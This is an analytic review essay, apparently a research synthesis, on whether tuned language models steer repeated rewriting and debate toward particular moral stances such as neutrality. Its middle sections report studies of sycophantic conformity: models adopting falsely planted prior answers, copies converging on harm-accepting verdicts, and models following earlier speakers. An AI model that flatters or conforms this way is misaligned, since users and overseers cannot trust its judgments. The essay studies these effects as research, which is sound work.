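All of this extrapolates from a single pass, since Liu and colleagues left longer chains to future work. The calculation is reasonable for a chain that passes on only the label, because each model then writes its argument from scratch. In a transmission chain, the next model receives the text itself, with its reasons and qualifications, and may preserve a neutral passage even if it would have mislabeled it. Chains that mix models would also have different rates at each step.

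How common neutral stances remain depends on how often other stances become neutral, as well as how often neutral ones change. GPT-5.4 read an argument for any other stance as neutral less than 0.1% of the time, so neutral stances that drift away are almost never replaced. Gemma kept 92% of neutral stances and turned 32% of "agree" stances neutral. It turned strong disagreement neutral least often, at 2.3%. If Gemma's average rates applied to every proposition, neutral stances would make up at least 22% of the total in the long run, because at least 2.3% of other stances would become neutral at each step while 8% of neutral ones would change. For GPT-5.4, they would make up less than 0.4%. The two models would therefore produce very different results on the same task, although both are tuned.

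### Why the results point in different directions

Liu and colleagues asked for a short argument consistent with a given stance. This task encourages forceful writing, because an argument usually makes a case for one side and 100 words leave little room for reservations. Many of the heavy users in the essay study instead started from an open question about money. A tuned model tends to answer such a question with considerations on both sides, which developers' rules on contested topics also encourage.

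The car essays give little support for the idea that editing also rewards balance. An editor who wants to improve an op-ed may remove weak objections and hesitant wording, which makes it more one-sided. Summarizing seems more likely to move a text toward neutral. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet to summarize 13,777 political news articles. GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of each article and summary. Of the slanted articles, 31% received a less slanted summary, while 95% of the neutral articles received a neutral one.

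Random rating errors cannot explain this pattern, because they would produce about as many changes in each direction. In an average browser, about 1,650 articles lost some of their slant and about 440 neutral ones gained some. If we treat every reduction as a full return to neutral and repeat the process at the same rates, the neutral share would rise from 61% to about 85%. Summaries toned down 56% of angry articles but only 21% of fearful ones, much as anxiety outlasted moral disgust in Ghafouri and Ferrara's Gemini chains. They also softened 41% of articles favorable to Republicans but 23% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect how the articles express their partisanship.

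Summaries are not always more neutral than their sources. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of news interviews shifted from neutral to negative framing almost as often as from negative to neutral. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that AI summaries of research often stated results too broadly, and that asking for faithfulness to the original doubled the likelihood of such claims. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 23% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, while the frequency of assertive words stayed the same. This is consistent with models removing caution, but researchers may have changed how they write for other reasons.

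"Neutral" also means different things in the two studies. An essay that answers "it depends" to whether money leads to happiness is neutral. A similarly balanced text on whether the use of AI should be abandoned leans toward no, because recommending safeguards implies keeping the technology. In one argument on that proposition, GPT-5.4 described abandonment as possibly premature and unregulated use as reckless. The human readers labeled the argument neutral, but GPT-5.4 labeled it "disagree". A model could therefore produce similarly even-handed text in both studies and appear to move toward neutral in one and away from it in the other.

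### What the studies can show about tuning

Both groups tested only tuned models. The essay study links neutral writing to heavy use of one tuned assistant, but a base model might have led to the same result. Human writing about money and happiness often concludes that money helps up to a point, so a model could have learned that answer in pretraining. Abdulhai and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that training on human feedback rewards text that most people find convincing, which would explain the increase in both emotional and analytical language.

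The results of Liu and colleagues count against a simple version of the tuning hypothesis, in which alignment fine-tuning gives every assistant a general pull toward neutral text. GPT-3.5 is the clearest case. Bhatia and colleagues found that models became more neutral when trained on its WildChat answers, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo kept only 31% of neutral stances when it had to write an argument from a stance label and then identify the stance from the argument. A model that gives neutral answers evidently won't always preserve neutrality in this task, although GPT-3.5 Turbo also preserved the other stances poorly and may simply have been bad at the task.

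These results also can't show that tuning makes stances more extreme. A base version of GPT-5.4 might exaggerate mild opinions even more, in which case tuning would have reduced the exaggeration.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured how closely base and tuned models matched human writing on several dimensions of style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. This suggests that tuning contributes to the impersonal style of AI-edited text, but it is little evidence about stance. Liu and colleagues' method could be used to compare base and tuned models on stance, because one version of their prompts includes three worked examples, which a base model could imitate without having learned to follow instructions.

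## Moral judgments of tuned models, alone and in groups

At least one experiment has given moral dilemmas to a base model and to versions of it with further training. Only the version tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases toward doing nothing and toward answering "no". But when tuned models discuss dilemmas with each other, they often become more willing to accept direct harm for a greater good. A single model's judgment can therefore be a poor predictor of the judgment a group reaches after discussion.

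### Inaction and the answer "no"

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would lead to a better result. People have this bias, and *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that it was stronger in tuned models. The paper's first study compared several models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas.

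The bias also showed up in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

A second bias concerned the wording of the question. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model with a yes-no bias may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and "no" again when asked whether to stay on it. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

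The two biases are easy to confuse because answering "no" often means recommending inaction. Suppose a model has no preference about acting but answers "no" 65% of the time. It recommends leaving the call in 35% of cases under the first wording and 65% under the second. Someone who used only the first wording would conclude that the model prefers inaction. The average across both wordings is 50%, which correctly shows no preference, and the 30-point difference measures the model's bias toward "no". Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in a second study and still found both biases.

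According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, their fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version tuned for chatbot use, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

This is good evidence that something in chatbot tuning produced the biases in Llama 3.1. The Centaur result also suggests that the content of the training matters, since fine-tuning on other data did not have the same effect. But the comparison covers one model family and treats chatbot tuning as a single step. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that training on ratings caused them, and Bhatia and colleagues found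 that most changes in stance happened earlier, during SFT.

The pretrained model may show neither bias simply because it answers "yes" or "no" at random, regardless of the dilemma. Ruling this out would require checking that its answers differ sensibly from one dilemma to the next. This explanation is less likely for Centaur, because it was trained to make choices like those of people in experiments.

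Other comparisons of base and tuned models on moral judgment are scarce. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a much larger test on psychology experiments in general, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. Base versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 predicted those responses better than the tuned versions. This fits the idea that tuning moves a model's choices away from people's, but it doesn't show that the tuned models moved toward inaction.

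### How much of the yes-no bias is about morality

A "no" to a yes/no question combines a moral verdict, the word "no" and the position of that word on the page. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three factors using 1.35 million calls to ten recent tuned models. Most of the calls used dilemmas taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials.

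Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let $d$ be the share of answers endorsing the action when "yes" endorses it, minus the share when "no" does. A consistent model has a $d$ of 0. Huang measured it once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first, which gives

$$\text{word}=\tfrac12(d_{\text{yes first}}+d_{\text{no first}}),\qquad \text{position}=\tfrac12(d_{\text{yes first}}-d_{\text{no first}})$$

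For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d$ was −0.91 with "yes" first, so the model answered "no" almost regardless of the question. The word "no" itself accounts for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. These published components imply that $d$ was −0.49 with "no" first.

To measure preference for the verdict itself, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and varied which letter meant "yes" and which option came first. Any remaining preference is for affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes.

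| Model, without reasoning | Usual yes-no test | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two models with the largest bias toward "no" had no detectable reluctance to endorse things. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test but tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. But when Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", this tendency fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

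Newer models still show the central finding of Cheung and colleagues, that rewording a moral question can reverse the answer. The tendency toward "no" is no longer general, since Claude Sonnet 5 leaned toward the word "yes". A bias toward "no" is also not good evidence of moral caution, because it was largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank by 0.70 when it reasoned before answering. Huang did not test the models from the earlier study, though, so their biases may have had different components. All ten models Huang tested were tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether tuning was the source of the biases.

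Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found similar problems in earlier research. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgments, and they concluded that previous findings about those judgments did not hold. Huang's last test is more encouraging. When models stated their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of 23,035 answers clearly chose one course of action. The median correlation between these choices and the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas was 0.87.

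A transmission chain also passes on free text, so a preference for the word "no" would rarely affect it. Omission bias could matter more, for example if each rewriting turned advice to intervene into advice to wait. Huang did not measure omission bias, because the analysis compared following a rule with maximizing benefits, regardless of which required action.

### Groups accept more direct harm

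If tuning does make a model cautious about causing harm, that caution might not last through a discussion. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six tuned models, alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model, on classic dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit more people. The models rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 meaning neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

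A lone model wrote one argument and gave a rating. In a group, the copies took turns for six rounds and ended each message with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating. The copies were told that the goal was "to come to a group consensus" and that they should adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it.

Models gave higher ratings in groups than alone. The overall coefficient was 0.31, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by $e^{0.31}$, or 1.36. For personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a person directly, such as by pushing one person to save five, the coefficient was 0.59 and the odds rose by a factor of 1.8. If a lone model rated such an act 4 or higher in 25% of cases, a group would do so in about 38%. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that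 kills one person to save several.

The table gives the coefficients for each model. The last two columns come from a separate set of dilemmas that distinguished harm through action from harm through omission.

| Model | Group effect, main dilemmas | Harm through action | Harm through omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.65 | +0.45 | −1.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | +1.23 | +1.59 | +0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.80 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
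| QwQ | +0.69 | +1.59 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.68 | −1.23 | +0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.57 (only in groups of three) | −0.24 | −1.92 |

All six models became more accepting on the main dilemmas, but not all did on the separate set. There, GPT-4.1 became much less accepting of harm through omission, and Qwen2.5 became less accepting of harm through action. Four models became more accepting of harmful action relative to harmful omission, as we would expect if discussion reduced omission bias. This evidence is rough because several of the individual changes were not significant. Qwen3 and QwQ also have identical figures for action, including the standard errors, possibly because of a copying mistake.

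#### What might push the ratings up

The instruction to agree explains why the copies' ratings converge but not why they rise. Two copies that start at 2 and 4 could settle on 3, which would leave the average unchanged.

Keshmirian and colleagues print one discussion in full. An enemy doctor will perform lethal experiments on one of a parent's two children, and will take both if the parent refuses to choose. The first copy rated the decision to choose one child at 2, and the second copy rated it at 3. Each then praised the other's points about coercion and the wish to save at least one child, and their next ratings were 4 and 5. One copy introduced the idea of "moral resilience", the other adopted it, and it came up in nearly every later message. By the sixth round both rated the decision at 6, and one gave it a 7 in its private reflection. This resembles the self-conversations in which each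 copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's tone, although the one printed example may not be typical.

The arguments also expressed less disgust in groups. A classifier labeled 39% of the lone models' arguments as mainly disgust, compared with 19% in groups, while fear rose slightly from 20% to 24%. Ghafouri and Ferrara's Gemini chains showed a similar pattern. The share of arguments that a second classifier labeled as approval rose from 12% to 33%, but some of this may be approval of the other copy's reasoning rather than of the act.

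The lone models never got six rounds to reconsider, so longer deliberation, rather than the group, may have made the models more accepting of harm for the greater good. That would be the explanation if a lone model shifted the same way after rereading its own argument several times. Human groups show a similar shift, so the models may also have learned it from accounts of people deliberating.

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the reason differs between models, with some becoming less sensitive to rules and others more impartial. Their data on this are hard to interpret because they write that impartial concern for everyone increased in groups, but their table shows it falling in five of the six models. The table also shows willingness to harm someone as a means to an end rising in five. If the signs in the table are right, greater impartiality is an unlikely explanation.

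#### A stance that training favors but discussion weakens

Keshmirian and colleagues expected the models' safety protocols to make them especially sensitive to direct, active harm. The ratings the models gave when working alone fit this expectation. On personal dilemmas, average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, so every model leaned toward calling the act unacceptable.

If safety tuning caused that aversion, discussion weakened a stance that training had favored. This is possible because a model's first answer is weak evidence of how it will respond to another copy's arguments. Tuning could make condemnation the most likely first answer while also teaching the model to be understanding toward whoever it is talking to. That understanding could then weaken the condemnation during discussion.

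This is a hypothesis, since Keshmirian and colleagues tested no base models. A base model might be just as averse to direct harm, because most human writing condemns killing, and groups of base models might soften in the same way. The result also comes from discussions in which every copy could read the whole history and had to seek agreement, so a chain that rephrases a condemnation might leave it intact.

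### The order of speaking

The effect of discussion also depends on when each model speaks. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about 1,000 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where readers judge whether the person telling a story was at fault. They selected the dilemmas on which readers disagreed most. The main debates involved GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and lasted up to four rounds.

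In parallel debates, two models gave their verdicts independently, then received each other's answers and could revise. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates.

In sequential debates, each model received the earlier verdicts before giving its own, and GPT-4.1 became the most conforming of the three. When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When Claude answered second, they agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 66% when neither could read the other's answer.

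Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate a model's tendency to repeat itself from its tendency to follow others. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were multiplied by 9.2 for each earlier speaker in the same round who had given it. One such speaker would raise a 30% probability to about 80%. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, where 1 would mean no effect.

The instructions cannot easily explain this conformity, because they prioritized finding the correct verdict and told the models not to change their verdicts merely to agree. In parallel debates, when another version of the instructions gave consensus the same weight as correctness, GPT-4.1 revised its verdicts much more often, but the models did not agree more often.

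A transmission chain is closer to the sequential format than the parallel one, so GPT-4.1 could appear to hold to its verdicts in parallel tests and still pass on whatever verdict it received in a chain. Speaking order also affected the outcome when all three models took part. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, more than 70% of debates found the storyteller not at fault, the verdict GPT-4.1 strongly favored. GPT-4.1's advantage disappeared when Claude spoke second.

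DeepSeek-V3.2 is also tuned, but by the same measure, each earlier speaker who gave a verdict roughly halved its odds of giving that verdict too, so tuning doesn't always produce conformity. The study didn't include base models, so we can't tell whether these differences come from tuning or from pretraining. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once, so the averages are more reliable than the outcome for any particular dilemma.

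### When a model holds its position

GPT-4.1 may have been so firm in parallel debates because it had already given its own verdict. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested how a supposed earlier answer affected eight tuned models on 78 dilemmas. They measured the probability each model assigned to each point on a seven-point scale between two options, then added a line to the prompt that falsely presented another position as somebody's previous answer.

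GPT-4o came to favor the planted position over its original one in 91% of cases when the prompt presented the planted position as the model's own answer. The rate was 44% when the prompt attributed the position to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. Newer models switched much less often, in 12% to 42% of cases when the position was presented as their own. Wang and Koch note that this fits developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

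In a chain, a model has no record of its own earlier judgment, so it lacks one source of stability that it would have in a debate. A model that behaves like GPT-4o may also give the incoming text less weight if the prompt says another AI wrote it.

Wang and Koch also varied how far an argument's position was from the model's own. When the two were at most two points apart, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap. At four points or more, they closed only 7% to 24% and gave almost no probability to the exact position the argument supported. Wang and Koch interpret this as resistance to distant views, but distant arguments may move a model about as far as nearby ones do. Closing 40% of a two-point gap is a shift of 0.8 points, and closing 15% of a five-point gap is a shift of 0.75.

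Over many steps, a model that would not jump from 2 to 6 in response to one argument might still reach 6 through a series of small moves, as the copies did when they discussed the parent's choice. Wang and Koch measured only one exchange at a time, so they did not test whether small moves add up.

In the last experiment, a model gave its judgment and then read arguments from three other copies, each with an assigned position. The two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed with them. The five more capable models held their position even when two of the three copies disagreed, and some were most confident when exactly one copy agreed with them. When all three copies disagreed, the more capable models gave up their position in 41.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the other two. The more capable models were also mostly newer, so changes in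 training could explain the difference as easily as capability.

In a transmission chain, the only possible support for a minority view is an opposing argument in the text itself. Such arguments may soon disappear, judging by how few perspectives remained in Ghafouri and Ferrara's data privacy chains.

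## Which moral stances could be stable endpoints of AI-mediated discourse

Alignment fine-tuning can make a stance a stable endpoint only if three conditions hold. The tuned model must favor the stance more than its base model does, since otherwise pretraining is the more likely cause. The stance must survive repeated restatement. Chains that start from opposing stances must also reach it, because a model that copies faithfully would preserve whatever stance it was given, so survival alone doesn't show that chains move toward a stance.

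Nobody seems to have put a moral stance through all three tests. The conclusions below come from studies of single answers, debates and one-step rewriting, so many of them could change with a different model or task.

| Stance | Tuned model favors it more than the base model | Survives restatement | Chains reach it from opposed starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on contested questions | Passes with some training data | Depends on the model | Some support from summaries and debates; fails in one argument-writing task |
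| Reluctance to cause direct harm | Partial pass, for a related trait in one model family | Weakens in discussion; not tested in rewriting | Not tested |
| Impartial concern for everyone | Not tested with an ordinary base model; fails in a specially trained one | Probably weakens in discussion; not tested in rewriting | Not tested |
| Approval of agreeable proposals | Mixed | Passes if the approval is strong | Fails in the same argument-writing task |
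| Procedural advice, such as consulting those affected | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A base model's moral stance is hard to compare with its tuned version's. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared how Olmo 3 models judge an act with how they choose when they have to act. The base model could only complete plain text, a format that gives inaccurate results for chat models, so the study treats the base model's figure as descriptive, not as a validated comparison. Suitable pairs of models exist. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how seven base models and their Instruct versions represent moral concepts internally, but a model can represent a concept without favoring it.

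A stance may survive because of the instruction the model receives. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told models to improve their answers morally, and the results settled after several rounds. They attribute this to the repeated instruction, which activates moral concepts and reduces the model's uncertainty.

### How the five candidates fare

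The evidence for a stable endpoint is strongest for neutrality, since Bhatia and colleagues made base models more neutral by fine-tuning them on neutral answers. Models differ in how well they preserve it. When models turned a stance into an argument and then back into a stance, Gemma kept neutral stances far more reliably than GPT-5.4 did. Movement toward neutrality also depends on the task. AI browsers often toned down slanted news, and several models moved toward neutral in debates, but GPT-5.4 hardly ever returned a committed stance to neutral in the argument-writing task.

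For reluctance to cause direct harm, the only comparison with a base model concerns a related trait, the preference for doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found this preference in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the pretrained version. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how the two traits can lead to different choices. In one case, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that prefers inaction neither asks nor objects, so the deer goes on suffering in the first case and dies in the second.

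Eight tuned models gave this pair of answers in 6% to 55% of 218 scenarios. The larger model in each family did so less often, with Llama 3.1 falling from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. Lee and colleagues chose these scenarios because simulated adherents of different ethical theories disagreed about them. The average rate was about 30%, compared with 12% in a random sample of the scenarios they left out. In this test, "no" always meant inaction, so a preference for that word, which Huang found in some models, could account for part of the result.

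Pretraining may matter too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a causal experiment and found that models' cognitive biases originate mainly in pretraining, though finetuning also influences them. They studied cognitive biases in general, so this doesn't overturn the Llama result, but it's a reason not to generalize from one model family.

Tuned models reject direct harm when questioned individually. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 older chat models a questionnaire that measures impartial concern separately from willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Eleven answered the harm items consistently, and nine of those accepted harm significantly less than a human sample did. However, this reluctance weakened in Keshmirian and colleagues' group discussions.

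Impartial concern looks less like a general product of assistant training. On the same questionnaire, the human average was 3.65 out of 7. Ten models scored significantly higher, but GPT-4 nearly matched the human average at 3.64, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored below it at 3.15 and 3.13. All these models were tuned, so tuning is evidently compatible with very different degrees of impartiality.

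Some tuning may even reduce concern for others. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on English questions about the treatment of animals. After SFT on general helpfulness data it scored 35.7%, and after SFT on programming data it scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change. The two versions differed only in their training data, so the kind of data matters. But the starting model's compassion had been added on purpose. Scores on the benchmark's control questions also fell by 33 points after helpfulness training, so part of the drop may reflect worse answers in general.

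Discussion may also reduce impartiality. If the signs in Keshmirian and colleagues' table are right, the drop in groups was significant for three of the six models.

Results on the base comparison are mixed for approval of agreeable proposals. Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna prefers to affirm whatever a question proposes. The same preference appeared in Claude Sonnet 5 (0.26 and 0.32 in two settings, where 1 is the maximum) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.22), but tuning made Llama 3.1 lean toward "no". GPT-5.4 nearly always kept strong approval in a single pass, but it kept strong opposition almost as often, so chains that started on opposite sides would mostly stay on those sides. None of these studies separated agreeable proposals from objectionable ones.

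None of the tests has covered procedural advice. It is a plausible meeting point, because people who disagree about a decision can often agree that someone should consult those affected. When GPT-5.4 was asked to mildly support abandoning AI, it instead called for careful regulation, which is closer to procedural advice. But procedural advice is often phrased as a qualification, and chains easily lose qualifications, as Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains about data privacy often lost trade-offs.

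### Adding people to the chain

Few public discussions pass through models alone. Suppose that $x$ is the average value of the texts in circulation, such as how neutral they are on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, people write a share $m$ of the new texts, with an average value of $h$. A model writes the rest by turning a text with value $x$ into one with value $I+sx$. The next average is

$$x_{\text{next}}=(1-m)(I+sx)+mh$$

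Setting $x_{\text{next}}$ equal to $x$ gives the endpoint:

$$x^*=\frac{(1-m)I+mh}{1-(1-m)s}$$

In a hypothetical example, two models would each end at 0.8 without people, and people write at 0.2. One model has a slope $s$ of 0.9 and the other 0.3.

| Human share | Endpoint with $s=0.9$ | Endpoint with $s=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
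| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The endpoint is a weighted average of the model's own endpoint and the human value, in which the human value has the weight

$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)(1-s)}$$

The attractor's strength, $1-s$, is the share of the distance to 0.8 that the model closes in one step. With $s=0.9$ and a human share of 10%, the model's pull is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ and the human pull is 0.10, so people have slightly more influence than the model. With $s=0.3$ and the same human share, the model's pull is 0.63, and people have only 14% of the influence.

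Attractor strength therefore matters as much as position. In an experiment without people, both models would reach 0.8 after enough steps, so the result would not show that a small human contribution shifts one endpoint much more than the other. To have as much influence as the model, people would have to write 9% of the texts when the attractor is the weaker one and 41% when it is the stronger one.

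Published strengths can't be used directly in this formula because the slope that Perez and colleagues report covers 50 steps. If a model moved texts by the same proportion at every step, a slope of 0.2 over 50 steps would equal about 0.97 per step. The endpoint would then fall to 0.33 if people wrote 10% of the texts at every step, but stay at 0.73 if they wrote that share only once every 50 steps. An attractor that looks strong in a long experiment may therefore be weak in a discussion that people join often.

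The calculation also assumes that people's views don't change. If their average moved halfway from 0.2 toward the average of the texts in circulation, the endpoint with $s=0.9$ and a human share of 10% would be 0.59 instead of 0.48. The human share may shrink as well. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) points out that people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out for themselves, so the supply of new human text depends on the models that later train on it.

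### What else could break or fix an endpoint

Using several developers' models can move an endpoint, though usually not to the midpoint between the models' own endpoints. Suppose half the steps use a model that ends at 0.8 with a slope of 0.9, and half use one that ends at 0.2 with a slope of 0.3. The discussion settles at 0.275, because the second model closes 70% of the distance to its endpoint at each step, while the first closes 10%.

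*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found distinct moral profiles for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. BlueSky Thinking's *The ChatGPT selfies that capture the myth of neutral technology* describes a study by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues in which 19 models described 3,991 political figures. Models of different origins differed systematically in how favorably they described the figures. But *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' moral choices share a core, with the Llama models as outliers. Mixing models from different developers can't remove a stance that all of the models favor.

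Developers can also change the rules they train on. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that companies responded by tuning their models against neutrality tests. The effect may be small, since Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that, except for Grok, chatbots had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

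Human selection could matter more than either, because people choose which texts to pass on. In the earlier two-state example, tuning left 78% of texts neutral. Now suppose that readers pass each committed text to twice as many others as each neutral one. If $n$ is the neutral share before a step, the share after rewriting is $f=0.182+0.766n$, and after sharing it is

$$\frac{f}{f+2(1-f)}$$

This settles at about 20% neutral. Tuning has an effect only through the few texts that change sides when rewritten, while readers' choices affect every text at every step. A platform that spreads outrage could therefore keep a discussion heated even if every model involved made texts calmer.

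Retraining on model output can make an endpoint harder to leave. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They measured how systematically the form of sentences followed their meaning. The Llama loops ended at 0.31 when they began with ordinary text and at 0.33 when they began with artificially regular text, which had scored much higher at the start. A chain with an attractor would also converge from different starting points.

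Discarding a random 30% of the passages made no real difference. When Guo and colleagues instead kept the 70% whose content a reader could best recover in tests, the measure stayed at 0.48. Filtering can evidently change where a loop ends, but only if it selects for something relevant.

In the unfiltered loops, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. If rarely stated moral views behave like rare constructions, retraining would remove them first. Later models would then seldom produce texts that could move a discussion away from the common views. This is an analogy, since the experiment didn't measure moral views.

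Fresh human text slows or stops such losses. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% of the original rare words. With 10% fresh human text in each generation it kept 49%, and with 30% it kept 75%. Le's formula for long-run survival is the human-share formula with $h=1$ and $I=0$, which describes a model that can pass on a rare item but never produces it again once it is lost.

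Retraining can also preserve views that people have given up. When facts changed between generations, Le's models kept giving outdated answers, more so when they inherited their predecessors' weights. Moral opinions also change, and models trained mostly on their predecessors' output might keep repeating the consensus of an earlier decade.

### Does trained neutrality protect pluralism?

If neutrality did become an endpoint, some would defend it on the grounds that restraint leaves people free to make up their own minds. A developer's policy quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and asks the assistant not to influence users' conclusions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system used across the world would spread one culture's dominance if it assumed a single moral doctrine.

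Stray and colleagues offer a more precise defense. They count an answer as neutral if both sides of an issue approve of it equally and no other answer would get higher equal approval. They appeal to John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form, and to John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. Answers with a paragraph for each side met the definition most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the rater's own side.

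Critics reply that balance is itself a position. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that moderate views between left and right are political views too, and that declining to take a side helps whichever side is already stronger. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a moral-judgment model called Delphi, concludes that apparent neutrality tends to present the dominant view as normal. For example, Dolan reports that when Cheung and colleagues asked models whether to legalize a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models tended to recommend keeping things as they were.

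Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think neutrality is worth approximating even though nobody can fully achieve it, because they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating it as a matter of degree. The objection that neutrality favors the stronger side also applies mainly to refusing to answer or advising inaction, since an answer that gives the best case for reform helps the reformers. Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes over values to avoid false balance about facts. They also want only enough neutral, widely trusted AIs to give people with opposing views a common source, and don't want every AI to be neutral.

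I find this reply persuasive against the simplest form of the objection, but it leaves open who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues took the two sides of each issue from a standard survey question, so a view outside both has no weight. They say the method can include more groups, but those groups have to be able to rate answers. Animals can't, and Seawell and colleagues argue that the guidelines for human raters also leave animals out. An answer about farming could win equal approval from everyone in the survey and still ignore the animals, which are most of those affected.

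Restraint has another drawback. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found that models' responses to ethically relevant actions agreed closely with one another, but only because the models praised and criticized users a great deal. A developer who wants an assistant to recognize cruelty as wrong has to accept some moral commentary. *Positive Alignment* makes a similar concession by denying that pluralism requires relativism. It proposes anchoring AI to values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, but admits that not everyone accepts even those.

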